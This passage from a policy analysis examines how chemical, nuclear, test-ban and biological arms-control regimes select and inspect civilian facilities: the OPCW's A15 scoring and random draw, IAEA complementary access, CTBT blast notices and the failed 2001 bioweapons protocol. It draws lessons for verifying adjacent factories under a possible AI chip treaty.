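The A15 score multiplies five numbers:

A15 = *N*^1.5 × *M* × *G* × *P* × *A*

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Plants on the site that make unscheduled organic chemicals | The number of plants |
| *M* | The site's yearly output | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for less or more |
| *G* | Main type of product | 1, 3 or 7 |
| *P* | Any plant making chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if yes, 1 if no |
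| *A* | Time since the last inspection | 1 if none in ten years; otherwise the years since, divided by 10 |

The power of 1.5 gives extra weight to sites with many plants. One plant counts as 1, four as 8 and nine as 27. The values for *G* follow the product codes of the United Nations trade classification. Soaps, paints and fertilisers get 1, plastics get 3, and medicines and pesticides get 7. The Secretariat based these values on what its inspectors had seen at such plants. *G* is the only factor that changed between A14 and A15.

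A site making 50,000 tonnes a year gets the same output factor as one making 500, probably because very large plants tend to make one product on dedicated equipment that is hard to switch to other products.

A paint factory with a single plant, an output of 500 tonnes and no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine scores 1. A pesticide site with four plants, one of which makes a phosphorus compound, and an output of 5,000 tonnes scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 1,176. In this example, neither has had a recent visit, so *A* is 1 for both.

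A chip treaty could score adjacent plants in the same way. The score might be the number of clean rooms multiplied by one factor for the finest lithography machine on the site and another for deep silicon etching, but states would first have to declare those facts. The A15 score uses only what states already report and the date of the last visit, so it cannot reflect whether a site has corrosion-resistant reactors, even though inspectors ask about them on arrival. If a chip treaty's declarations covered only a plant's name, main product and size, the selection could not take into account whether a sensor plant had old lithography machines or much better ones.

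### Four pools

Each year the Secretariat ranks each state's sites that have never been inspected by score. The top third go into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. The Secretariat then merges the pools from every state into worldwide pools A, B and C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D.

The Secretariat sets aside part of each year's inspections for pool D, which is for repeat visits. The Director-General fixed this share at 5 percent from 2005 to 2011, and by 2015 it was 20 percent. Of the remaining inspections, 85 percent go to pool A, 10 percent to pool B and 5 percent to pool C. With 20 percent set aside for pool D, pool A gets 68 percent of all inspections (0.85 × 0.80). The small shares for pools B and C are for deterrence, because they mean that even a low-scoring plant may be inspected.

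Under this arrangement, the *A* factor has almost no effect. Every site in pools A, B and C is there because inspectors have never visited it, so its *A* is always 1, and the factor changes the odds only in pool D.

The Secretariat also ranks each country's sites separately, so even a state with only harmless plants has a top third. In the 2022 selection, 14 percent of the sites in pool A scored below 10.

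### Why a high score helps so little

The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) compared the 2022 inspection plan with the list of sites open to inspection. The budget covered only 110 OCPF inspections that year, so the Secretariat based its analysis on a full plan of 162. Sites scoring 100 or more made up 22 percent of the list and received 40 percent of the planned inspections. Sites scoring 10 to 99 made up half the list and received 32 percent. The lowest-scoring group made up 28 percent of the list and received 28 percent of the planned inspections.

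The method therefore favours relevant sites, but less than the Secretariat had hoped. In 2011 the Secretariat expected 54 percent of inspections to go to sites scoring 100 or more. Part of the shortfall may be a natural result of inspectors working through the high-scoring sites and moving them into pool D.

The OPCW also found that a site's score has a limited effect on its chance of inspection once the site is in its pool. In pool A, sites scoring below 10 made up 14 percent of the pool but received 25 percent of the 2022 inspections, while sites scoring 100 or more made up 37 percent and received 42 percent. Most of the targeting comes from dividing sites into the three pools.

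The mathematics of the draw probably explains this. For each pool, the Secretariat gives every state two sets of points:

geographical points = 1 + √*n* / 2

technical points = 1 + √*S* / 2

Here *n* is the number of the state's sites in the pool and *S* is the sum of their scores. The Secretariat converts each set of values into shares of the world total, and a state's chance in one draw is the average of its two shares. Each site in the state gets an equal part of the geographical half of that chance and a part of the technical half in proportion to its score.

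The square roots greatly favor states with few sites. Suppose one state has 350 sites in pool A with an average score of 100, and another has a single site with a score of 1. The first state gets 10.4 geographical points, or 0.03 per site, while the lone site gets 1.5, about fifty times as many. The first state also gets 94.5 technical points, or 0.27 for an average site, while the lone site again gets 1.5. So a site with the lowest possible score gets more points of both kinds than a typical high-scoring site because of the country it is in.

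This is a reasonable tradeoff for geographical balance if the risk is similar everywhere, but for adjacent plants the risk probably differs between countries. Few countries have the engineers and equipment to run a hidden AI chip line, so a draw that used the same square roots would send many inspectors to countries that could not run one.

The annual cap pushes inspections in the same direction. In some states the draw selected more sites than Part IX allows inspectors to visit, so the Secretariat moved the excess inspections to other states in the order of selection. Asian states had 59 percent of the inspectable sites but 51 percent of the planned inspections. Eastern Europe had 4 percent of the sites and 8 percent of the inspections, and Latin America and the Caribbean had 5 percent and 8 percent.

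Under the Executive Council's 2011 guidelines, at least half of the states with inspectable industry, and preferably 60 percent, should also receive an inspection each year. The 2022 plan covered 42 of 79 states, or 53 percent. Sites in states with similar industries can still have quite different chances of inspection, since states that declared between 105 and 160 sites were due between two and nine inspections.

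### What a year of inspections amounts to

For 2015, the Secretariat selected 169 of 4,278 inspectable OCPF sites, about one in 25. Inspectors had never visited 135 of them, and the other 34 were repeat visits. In 2024, inspectors visited a smaller share, 137 of 4,441 sites, or about one in 32, according to the OPCW (2025).

| Group | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days | Inspector-days per inspection |
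|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 229 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 98 | 10 |
| OCPFs | 4,441 | 137 | 1,141 | 8 |

OCPFs accounted for more than two thirds of industry inspections but about half of the inspector-days. An OCPF inspection takes less than half the effort of a Schedule 2 inspection, mostly because the treaty limits OCPF inspections to a day.

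The Secretariat saves travel by sending one team to two or more sites on the same trip. It ran 54 such trips in 2024, 42 of them within a single country. Display and solar plants tend to be in industrial clusters, so chip inspectors could also visit several sites per trip.

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections across all four groups every year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and recovered to 200 by 2024. In November 2025 the member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The OPCW (2025) budget includes €33.2 million for verification in 2026 and €34.2 million in 2027, out of a total of about €82 million a year. The verification money also pays for checks on old and abandoned chemical weapons, so dividing the 2026 figure by 210 would overstate the cost of an industry inspection.

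The 2027 figure of 241 may have changed, because the member states made that year's budget provisional and planned to reassess it in 2026. Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* lists a new draft budget for 2027 among the Executive Council's decisions for 7 October 2026.

### What inspectors have found

None of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 ended in an "uncertainty", and eleven ended with an "issue requiring further attention". In 108 of the 200, the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration. Three teams arrived at an OCPF and found that it had been open to inspection only because of errors in the declaration.

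Paperwork problems on this scale matter because the draw for inspections depends on the declarations. The People's Republic of China (2023) listed the items that inspectors most often find wrong in a position paper for the convention's fifth review conference. For ordinary plants, they include the product codes, the number of plants, and the number of plants that work with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. These are the *G*, *N* and *P* of the A15 score. A site's score is divided by seven if the company either overlooks its one fluorine plant or files a medicine under the code for soap. Such an error could be a clerk's honest mistake or a government's deception, and it would move the site towards pool C either way.

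Late declarations cause a similar problem, because a site that has not been declared by the day of the draw cannot be selected. In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that declared their past activities did so on time. The lists of ordinary plants were still largely up to date, since states had updated 99.5 percent of the entries.

Trade records are much less consistent. States reported 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold for 2023, and in 567 of them the exporter's and importer's figures did not match. China attributes the mismatches to differences in how countries add up customs data, and says that expert meetings reached the same view. A chip treaty that tracks etching and deposition tools across borders by comparing two governments' reports could have the same problem. Matching should be easier for these tools if the treaty requires states to report their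 serial numbers, which bulk chemicals do not have.

The OPCW has made its serious discoveries by other routes. In Syria, a dedicated team spent ten years checking the government's declaration of its weapons programme against other evidence. Under that pressure Syria amended the declaration twenty times, adding a weapons production facility, four research and development facilities, and work on six chemical agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the team had raised were still open. In November 2018, inspectors also found a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian research centre at Barzah, where the Executive Council had ordered twice-yearly inspections with sampling and access to every room.

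Inspectors took samples at only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024. The clean record of ordinary plants is therefore weak evidence that nobody has misused one. If a government had run a hidden weapons line in a single average OCPF for ten years, the probability that the draw would have selected that plant at the 2024 rate is about 27 percent. The inspectors would then have had one day on site to find the line, after giving five days' notice. Still, that risk may lead a government to prefer a military site that the draw does not include.

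### China's place in the system

China has more declared chemical sites than any other state. The foreword to 国家履行《禁止化学武器公约》工作办公室's *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)* (2025), the 2016 report of the Chinese office that implements the convention, gives 1,347 declared "facilities", or 26 percent of the 5,220 that all states declared. In *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts plant sites instead. A plant site is everything a company runs in one place, and it can contain many plants. China declared 1,450 of these for 2022, of which 1,390 were above the threshold for inspection, about 28 percent of the world's inspectable total. The two totals may be in different units, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth. Both cover all of the treaty's groups, not just OCPFs.

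The 2016 report's chapter *On-site Inspections by OPCW* gives the clearest picture of a normal year. Inspectors made 28 visits to Chinese industry: 8 to Schedule 2 plants, 7 to Schedule 3 plants and 13 to ordinary plants, which Chinese regulations call category 4. Nine were in Jiangsu, five in Zhejiang, four in Shandong, and the other ten were spread over seven provinces and cities. The report's foreword counts 10 visits to the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War, while the chapter counts 11, but the industry figures are the same in both.

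The 7 Schedule 3 visits and 13 visits to ordinary plants total 20, the most that Part IX allows. At 20 visits a year across well over a thousand sites, each site would get one on average every sixty or seventy years. The world average for OCPFs in 2024 was one every 32 years. If China's share of visits had matched its 28 percent share of inspectable sites, it would have received about 41 of the 147 inspections of Schedule 3 and ordinary plants that year.

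The shared ceiling also meant that each of the 7 Schedule 3 visits took a place that could have gone to an ordinary plant. A chip treaty with one cap for everything below the leading fabs would have the same problem, which separate caps would avoid. Under one cap, inspectors would presumably go first to older logic fabs, which are closer to AI chips, and a country with many of those might have no visits left for its display and solar plants.

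China calls itself the most inspected member state, and by total inspections it is. According to the Chinese government's arms-control paper of November 2025, carried by China Daily, China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities. No other state had passed 500 civilian inspections. Much of China's total comes from Schedule 2 plants, where the treaty sets no national limit on inspections. In its *General Debate Statement by the Chinese Delegation* (2023), the Chinese Delegation to the OPCW expected just over 30 inspections that year, about 17 of them under Schedule 2, which it put at 35 percent of the world total.

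So China bears the largest burden, but an ordinary Chinese plant is much less likely than the average plant to be inspected. Even if all 508 civilian inspections had gone to different sites, nearly 900 of the 1,390 inspectable sites would never have had one.

The pandemic caused a bigger gap. China and the Secretariat agreed a temporary arrangement in early 2022, and inspectors made 14 Schedule 2 visits and one Schedule 1 visit that year, but none to ordinary plants, in the country with more than a quarter of the world's sites. Inspections of every type resumed in 2023. A chip treaty that relied on spot checks would need a substitute for a year like that, such as cameras or machine records that inspectors can read remotely.

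China has done more on declarations than the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. Many companies could not tell whether their products counted as discrete organic chemicals, so in 2018 the government compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 such chemicals with names, formulas and product codes. The Secretariat checked the catalogue, and China published it in 2019 for anyone to download. Companies file their data online, and provincial implementation offices oversee them, along with city and county offices in the main chemical regions. Many display and solar factories are in the same provinces, so China could build on this system to declare them. A similar catalogue of machine models, showing whether each can help make AI chips, would be worth compiling.

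### What China wants changed

In its 2023 position paper, China starts from the principle that changes to industry verification should place no additional burden on companies. It asks the Secretariat to simplify the procedures for trips that cover several sites, and it wants to reduce "ambiguity and arbitrary discretion" in how inspectors judge what they find. It also holds that temporary measures need a mandate from the Executive Council or from all the member states. This requirement could apply to the method for drawing sites, because the Director-General introduced it and the Council only took note of the recommendation behind it.

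China also wants the Secretariat to reassess the risk of facilities declared for a Schedule 2 group that includes flame retardants, and to inspect them less often. Makers of flame retardants have been moving away from older types that contain halogens, and this group now accounts for 60 to 70 percent of declared Schedule 2 facilities. The treaty assumed that industry would not make Schedule 2 chemicals in large quantities, but it now does so for some chemicals in this group. Fewer inspections would also mostly benefit China, which receives about a third of those under Schedule 2. A chip treaty could face similar pressure to reduce inspections if machines on its list became common in ordinary industry.

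For ordinary plants, the main dispute is about geographical balance. China says an equitable geographical spread should be the primary factor in the draw. Part IX lists this factor first but does not rank it above the others, and the Secretariat gives geography and relevance equal weight.

China is concerned about a "tipping point" that the Secretariat expected five to eight years after 2023. Because most inspections go to sites that have never had one, states with small industries are running out of new sites. The Secretariat expected the number of states with uninspected OCPFs to fall from 50 to 30. Its analysis of the 2022 plan similarly showed that three quarters of the states had few or no new sites left, fifteen more would soon be in that position, and only four or five would still have many. After the tipping point, the draw would keep selecting sites in the same few countries, certainly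 including China.

The annual cap of 20 inspections per state would limit the effect. The five states could take at most 100 a year between them, and Schedule 3 plants would use some of those places. If the Secretariat kept 80 percent of its inspections for new sites, it would need about 110 places at the 2024 level. Once the available places ran out, it would have to use its remaining inspections on plants it had already inspected, whatever the priority rules. Inspections in China would therefore rise to the cap and stay there, but they had already reached it in 2016.

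China's remedy is to treat a site as uninspected once enough years have passed since its first inspection. Thousands of older sites, many of them in Europe and other regions with mature industries, would then return to pools A, B and C. This would shift visits away from China, but it is also good inspection practice, because a clean visit in 2005 reveals little about a plant in 2026. China also suggests repeat visits to sites where inspectors recorded an uncertainty or an unresolved issue, and to sites whose output or number of plants has changed a lot. Inspectors recorded only eleven such issues in all of 2024, so following them up would take few resources.

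For adjacent plants, a chip treaty would do better to let a site's odds of inspection rise steadily with the time since its last visit, and to raise them after a large equipment purchase, than to always put new sites first. A display factory can change hands or get new machines within a year or two, and a visit before the change would not help much.

By November 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs was asking member states to "actively promote the reform of the industry inspection mechanism". In its 2023 conference statement, the Chinese delegation had complained that American sanctions were disrupting a Chinese laboratory that the OPCW relies on. Chip export controls would probably come up in the same way in talks on a chip treaty.

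Other governments are mainly worried that there are too few inspections. In October 2025 India's delegation to the OPCW objected in *Administrative and Financial Matters* that the budget could have paid for 241 inspections in 2026 without growing. A month later, in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, it called 241 a restoration of the old level rather than an increase, and suggested that late payments by member states could cover any shortfall in 2027. In its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed the planned return to 241. It repeated its support in March 2026 in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

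But more inspections would not close the gap in China, because the Secretariat would have to send the extra teams to countries still below their inspection ceiling.

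## Nuclear agreements that reach civilian workshops and mines

The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, also keeps a list of civilian factories that could help a weapons programme, but it does not choose which ones to visit at random. Its rules for them are in the Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its ordinary inspection agreement. Under the ordinary agreement, a state reports its nuclear material and inspectors check the amounts. The Additional Protocol extends the reporting to uranium mines and to places with no nuclear material, such as a workshop that makes tubes for uranium centrifuges. A display or sensor factory would be in much the same position as that workshop under a chip treaty, since it contains no AI chips unless someone is violating the treaty.

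### What inspectors missed in Iraq

IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared under an ordinary inspection agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium at sites Iraq had never reported. (Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction.) The inspection system had concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and that this drove governments to strengthen the system.

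The IAEA already had the legal right to check that a state's declarations were complete, but according to its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the ordinary safeguards agreement gives it limited tools for doing so. Inspectors cannot find an enrichment plant by measuring uranium if the plant has not received any yet. But somebody has to make the plant's equipment, often in an ordinary metalworking shop, and a government can be asked where that happens. An IAEA committee negotiated the new rules, the Model Additional Protocol, in 1996 and 1997, and *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) documents the talks.

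Baker knows of no major failure by the combined system, though few states are known to have seriously tested it.

### Fifteen activities

Annex I of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), the standard text for these agreements, lists fifteen activities. States must declare any location that carries out one of them.

| Purpose | Listed activities |
|---|---|
| Enriching uranium | Making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling centrifuges; making diffusion barriers; making or assembling laser systems, electromagnetic separators, extraction columns or uranium plasma systems; making separation nozzles or vortex tubes |
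| Running a reactor | Making zirconium tubes, control rods or nuclear-grade graphite; making or upgrading heavy water |
| Handling used fuel | Making transport flasks, fuel-chopping machines or tanks shaped to prevent a chain reaction; building hot cells (shielded rooms where operators work by remote control) |

The definitions are narrow. Graphite counts only if its impurities are below five parts per million of boron equivalent and its density is above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre. Zirconium tubes count only if they are designed for a reactor, their hafnium content is below one part in 500, and the maker handles more than 500 kilograms of them in twelve months. A company that makes zirconium pipes for chemical plants does not have to appear on the list.

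The duty to declare applies to making a listed item, so a workshop that owns a machine capable of shaping rotor tubes, but uses it for something else, does not have to be declared. A chip treaty that copied this approach would list the makers of lithography lenses, extreme ultraviolet light sources and the machines that stack memory dies. That list would be short and include hardly any display or solar factories. To reach those factories, the treaty would have to require declarations from any plant that owns a listed machine.

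Many of the definitions also apply only to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. The same wording in a chip treaty would exclude most deposition and etching tools, because their makers sell them to several industries. Drafters could instead define those tools by performance, for example by how deep and narrow a hole an etching tool can cut.

The IAEA's Board of Governors can amend the nuclear list on the advice of a group of experts, and the change takes effect four months later without new ratifications. This procedure would suit a chip treaty well, because a list of chip-making machines would need changes much more often than a list of reactor parts.

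### What a state reports

A state describes the scale of operations at each workshop. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect. By 15 May each year, the state must update it or report that nothing has changed.

For uranium mines, and for plants that concentrate uranium or thorium ore, a state declares the location, whether the site is operating, and how much it could produce in a year. The state reports actual production only as a national total, unless the IAEA asks about a particular mine, and it does not have to account for every drum of ore concentrate. It also reports each place that holds more than ten tonnes of uranium or twenty tonnes of thorium not yet pure enough for reactor fuel or enrichment, even if the owner intends it for a non-nuclear use.

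States must declare nuclear sites in more detail, providing a map and a general description of every building, including its use and, where this is not obvious, its contents. The duty continues after a plant closes, and inspectors can still visit after decommissioning to confirm that the essential equipment has gone or no longer works. Both rules would close gaps in the chemical declarations. A display company would have to describe the small building behind its panel line, and a closed solar factory would stay on the list until its clean room was stripped.

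Under the Additional Protocol, the exporting state reports its shipments of listed equipment every quarter, giving the quantity of each and the place where the buyer will use it. The importing state confirms the details only if the IAEA asks. This produces fewer clerical mismatches than the chemical system, in which exporter and importer both report and their figures often disagree.

### Visits that start with a question

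The protocol forbids the IAEA to check these declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot visit every declared workshop in turn. A yearly random draw from the list would probably break the rule as well. The visits the protocol does allow are called "complementary access", and the grounds for them depend on the place.

The IAEA can request access to a workshop only to resolve a question about whether the state's information is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in that information. For instance, a state might report that its only rotor workshop makes 200 tubes a year while another government confirms importing 500 from it. The IAEA must normally let the state explain before it requests access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. A state that is "unable" to provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in some other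 way, which leaves a considerable loophole for a government that wants to keep inspectors out.

This loophole does not apply to mines or to buildings on nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit a selection of these places, without needing a question to resolve, to assure themselves that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

The IAEA can also ask to take environmental samples, such as soil, water or surface wipes, at any other location in the country. Inspectors may look around only if the sample results do not resolve the question. Sampling works because uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later. An AI chip line leaves no trace as distinctive, so chip inspectors would need to see the room.

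The IAEA gives 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and planned activities, but notice can be as short as two hours for a building on a nuclear site that inspectors are already visiting. Visits take place during working hours, and state officials may accompany the inspectors if they do not delay them. At a workshop, inspectors can look around, take samples, measure radiation, and examine relevant production and shipping records. At an etching-tool maker, the shipping records would probably be the most useful, because they show which factories have the machines.

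A state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, safety, or information that would help someone build a bomb. It can identify the sensitive places in advance in its declaration. These arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is at the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for ordinary chemical plants give the inspected state more freedom to limit access.

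### How the IAEA decides where to look

Without random selection, the IAEA compares everything it knows about a state: its declarations, inspectors' findings, satellite images, published material and tips from other governments. It also works out the routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb and how long each would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sorts these routes into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term. The IAEA puts more inspection effort into shorter routes and those with more sensitive materials. Experts from member states helped define a model of a secret plant, including standard processing times and the industry a state would need to build it.

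An AI chip treaty could do the same. Its staff would estimate how long each country would need to set up a hidden chip line, given its engineers, machines and clean rooms. A country with one sensor plant and no lithography engineers would then get few visits, which is not the case under the chemical draw. The drawback is that staff judgement would replace a published formula. The IAEA tries to limit that problem with standard procedures and several layers of internal review. China has complained of arbitrary discretion by chemical inspectors, and would want controls at least as strict as the IAEA's.

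### How many states, and how many visits

In June 2025, 191 states had inspection agreements with the IAEA, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA applies the same measures in Taiwan, so the three-way arrangement there already covers more than nuclear plants. Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). At the end of 2023, the states without a protocol in force included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

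For a state with only the ordinary agreement, the IAEA concludes that its declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has an additional protocol, the IAEA can, after a long evaluation, conclude this about all of the state's nuclear material. According to the European Union, 75 states had this "broader conclusion" in the latest annual report, and another 63 were still under evaluation. The IAEA then adjusts how often it visits the state's declared plants, since it is more confident that there are no secret ones. A chip treaty could offer a similar exchange, with fewer visits to leading logic fabs for a state that declared its adjacent plants and answered questions about them. China might find that easier to accept than a duty that only adds inspections.

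Complementary access is a small part of the IAEA's work. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 complementary access visits among that year's 3,011 field verifications, up from 140 visits in 2017. About 130 states had protocols in 2018, so the average was less than one and a half visits per state. The 183 include visits to buildings on nuclear sites as well as to workshops and mines, so inspectors cannot have visited many workshops that year.

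The states that matter most for chips have had the lightest declaration and inspection duties. The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, choose which of the Additional Protocol's measures to accept. Britain's agreed text, for example, requires it to describe Annex I workshops only where they have links with nuclear fuel operations in a state without nuclear weapons (UK Government, 2018). In 2023, the IAEA inspected only ten selected facilities across all five countries. The protocol is a good model for the wording of a duty, but it is little evidence that the United States or China would accept that duty at home.

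### Uranium particles in Iran

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021 under its nuclear deal with six world powers. During that time the IAEA asked about four locations that Iran had not declared. Inspectors visited three of them, Turquzabad in 2019 and Varamin and Marivan in 2020, and found man-made uranium particles at each (IAEA 2024).

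The IAEA spent years asking Iran to explain the particles. In 2023 Iran gave information about one location, and the IAEA stopped treating that question as outstanding but did not change its view of what had happened there. The European Union still described unresolved issues in June 2026. Visits under the protocol therefore produced physical evidence to support a suspicion, but they could not make Iran account for it. Inspectors obtained that evidence because they had the power to sample undeclared locations, and checking the declared workshops would not have produced it.

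Under the nuclear deal, the IAEA also monitored the workshops where Iran made centrifuge rotors and bellows (flexible joints in the rotor), partly with cameras. Iran stopped carrying out its commitments in February 2021, and in June 2022 it had all the monitoring equipment installed under the deal removed. The IAEA no longer knows how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran has made. In 2023 Iran let the agency install cameras at workshops in Esfahan but withheld the recordings.

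A gap like this is very hard to repair, because returning inspectors can count the parts they see but not the ones that left while they were away. Etching and lithography machines would pose the same problem. If inspectors could not monitor a Chinese toolmaker for a year, they would have to search for its machines in every factory that might have bought one, including display and solar plants. The treaty should also take full effect before anyone relies on it, because a state can abandon an agreement it applies only provisionally more easily than it can withdraw from one in force.

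### Reporting large blasts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force. According to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, nine signatories have yet to ratify it and nine other states have not signed. Its monitoring network is already operating, though. The treaty text published by the CTBTO, which runs the network, provides for 321 stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, or airborne radioactive material. Over 300 of the network's facilities were certified by the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO (2026).

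A large mine blast can look like a small nuclear test in seismic data. The treaty's data centre screens out events that fit an earthquake or an ordinary blast, but some events remain doubtful. An explanation from the government concerned would cost much less than an on-site inspection, which a member state could request after the treaty takes effect. Up to 40 people could search as much as 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, and possibly 70 more.

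Part III of the treaty's protocol therefore asks states to report voluntarily any single chemical explosion equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more, in advance if possible. The report gives the place, time, type and amount of explosive, arrangement of the charges and purpose. For other blasting on that scale, such as routine work at a big open-pit mine, states give yearly information about the sites and how often they blast. They may also invite officials to visit. The reports also help to calibrate the stations, because they give the size and position of each blast.

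Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) lists voluntary notices as one of three parts of the treaty's verification system, alongside the stations and the inspections. But the yearly reports are due to start only when the treaty takes effect, so no record shows whether mining countries would keep them up.

| | What makes it reportable | What leads to a visit | Notice |
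|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chemical plant | Yearly output above a threshold | Weighted random draw | 120 hours |
| Workshop | Making a listed item | A question the state has not settled | 24 hours |
| Uranium mine | Being a mine | The IAEA's own choice | 24 hours |
| Large blast | One explosion of 300 tonnes or more | The state's invitation | By agreement |

The chemical rules cover most of an industry, and inspectors check a sample of it. The nuclear rules for workshops and blasts apply only to particular products or events and do not affect most of the metalworking and mining industries. This keeps the burden low, but inspectors then depend on someone noticing that something is wrong.

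Voluntary reporting of blasts could still work because monitoring stations record a large explosion whether or not anyone reports it. A government that doesn't report one faces awkward questions, so it has a reason to send the notice. No sensor detects a display company refitting a clean room, and export records would not show the tools that a Chinese factory buys from domestic suppliers. Beijing would therefore have little reason to send voluntary notices, so the treaty would have to make them compulsory.

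## The biological weapons protocol that failed in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ and toxin weapons, but it has no inspectors and no binding system of declarations. In 1994 its members set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would add both. The group met in Geneva from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the chairman's draft and the talks collapsed.

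The negotiators faced the same problem with vaccine, drug and biotechnology plants that a chip treaty would face with display, solar, compound-semiconductor and MEMS plants. A vaccine maker grows dangerous microbes in steel tanks called fermenters, and the same tanks could grow microbes for a weapon. Makers of antibiotics, enzymes and yeast own similar equipment. This work is all lawful, and much of it protects public health. The group's mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, called for measures that covered "all relevant facilities and activities" but were "as non-intrusive as possible".

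### What the chairman proposed

By 2001 the negotiators' joint draft ran to 343 pages. According to Guthrie (2023), it still had more than 1,200 pairs of square brackets marking disputed wording. Guthrie, who reports on the Convention's meetings, doubts the common belief that the protocol was nearly finished. On 30 March the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued his own text with a compromise on every open point. He proposed an organisation of about 250 people, modelled on the OPCW.

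*The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reviews the draft article by article. Every year, states would declare their biological defence programmes and all their laboratories at the highest level of containment. They would declare a laboratory one level down only if it was larger than 100 square metres and had made vaccines, carried out certain other production, or genetically modified a listed microbe or toxin. The same size threshold would apply to containment laboratories for plant diseases. States would also declare certain vaccine and microbe production, as well as work with listed agents that involved particular production equipment, genetic engineering or aerosols.

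Most of these triggers combine a physical feature with an activity. This keeps the list short, but a government could leave a laboratory off it by limiting the floor area to 95 square metres. The chemical rules for ordinary plants instead use a crude output threshold, which produces a very long list.

After the declarations, the protocol provided for three kinds of visit and two kinds of investigation. The table leaves out voluntary assistance visits, which a state could request for help with its paperwork.

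| | What starts it | Notice | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transparency visit | A draw among declared facilities | 14 days | 4 people |
| Clarification visit | The host's offer, or a vote of the Executive Council if a question stays open | 7 days if the Council imposes it | Declaration questions only |
| Facility investigation | A member's request and a majority vote in the Council | 12 hours before the team enters the country | 25 people, 84 hours |
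| Field investigation | A member's request; the voting rule depends on the case | 12 hours before the team enters the country | 30 people, 30 days |

The organisation could make at most 120 visits a year, of which 60 to 90 would be random. No state would receive more than seven random visits a year, and no facility more than three in five years. Each state that declared anything would receive at least two in five years. Within those limits, a state's chance of a visit would be proportional to the number of facilities it declared. This method is simpler than the OPCW's draw, and it ignores how easily each facility could make a weapon.

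Facility investigations were the equivalent of challenge inspections but were harder to start, because a majority of the Council had to vote in favour. According to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, the investigated state could take up to 108 hours to provide access, would have the final say on how much the team saw, and could refuse sampling.

### Practice visits and the drug companies

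Several governments, including Britain and Brazil in a joint exercise, tried out visits at vaccine and drug plants during the 1990s. They mostly reported that a host could protect its secrets while the visitors checked a declaration. These governments generally wanted visits in the protocol, and the host companies were volunteers with no violations to hide. The exercises were therefore a fair test of the burden on a company that followed the rules, but they could not show whether a visit would detect a violation.

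Some governments drafted protocol text based on the idea. The United Kingdom proposed its version in *Random visits* (1998), and Brazil, Chile, New Zealand and Norway followed a month later with *Proposed language for the section on randomly-selected visits and Annex B* (1999).

The big American drug companies, through their trade association PhRMA, opposed random visits and would accept only investigations of a specific suspicion. The chemical industry had already expected inspections, so it wanted a wide pool of plants to spread them across. Drug companies could hope for no routine inspections, so any random visit was an added burden. They also had more to lose, because a stolen production strain can give a competitor much of the manufacturing process.

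Tóth's text made substantial concessions to them. Plants that used microbes to make products for public sale, such as antibiotics, would have to provide only general information. They would be exempt from random visits until at least the first review conference, about five years after the protocol took effect.

### The American objections and how well they hold up

On 25 July 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. His speech, in the U.S. State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), is the fullest official case against random visits to lawful plants.

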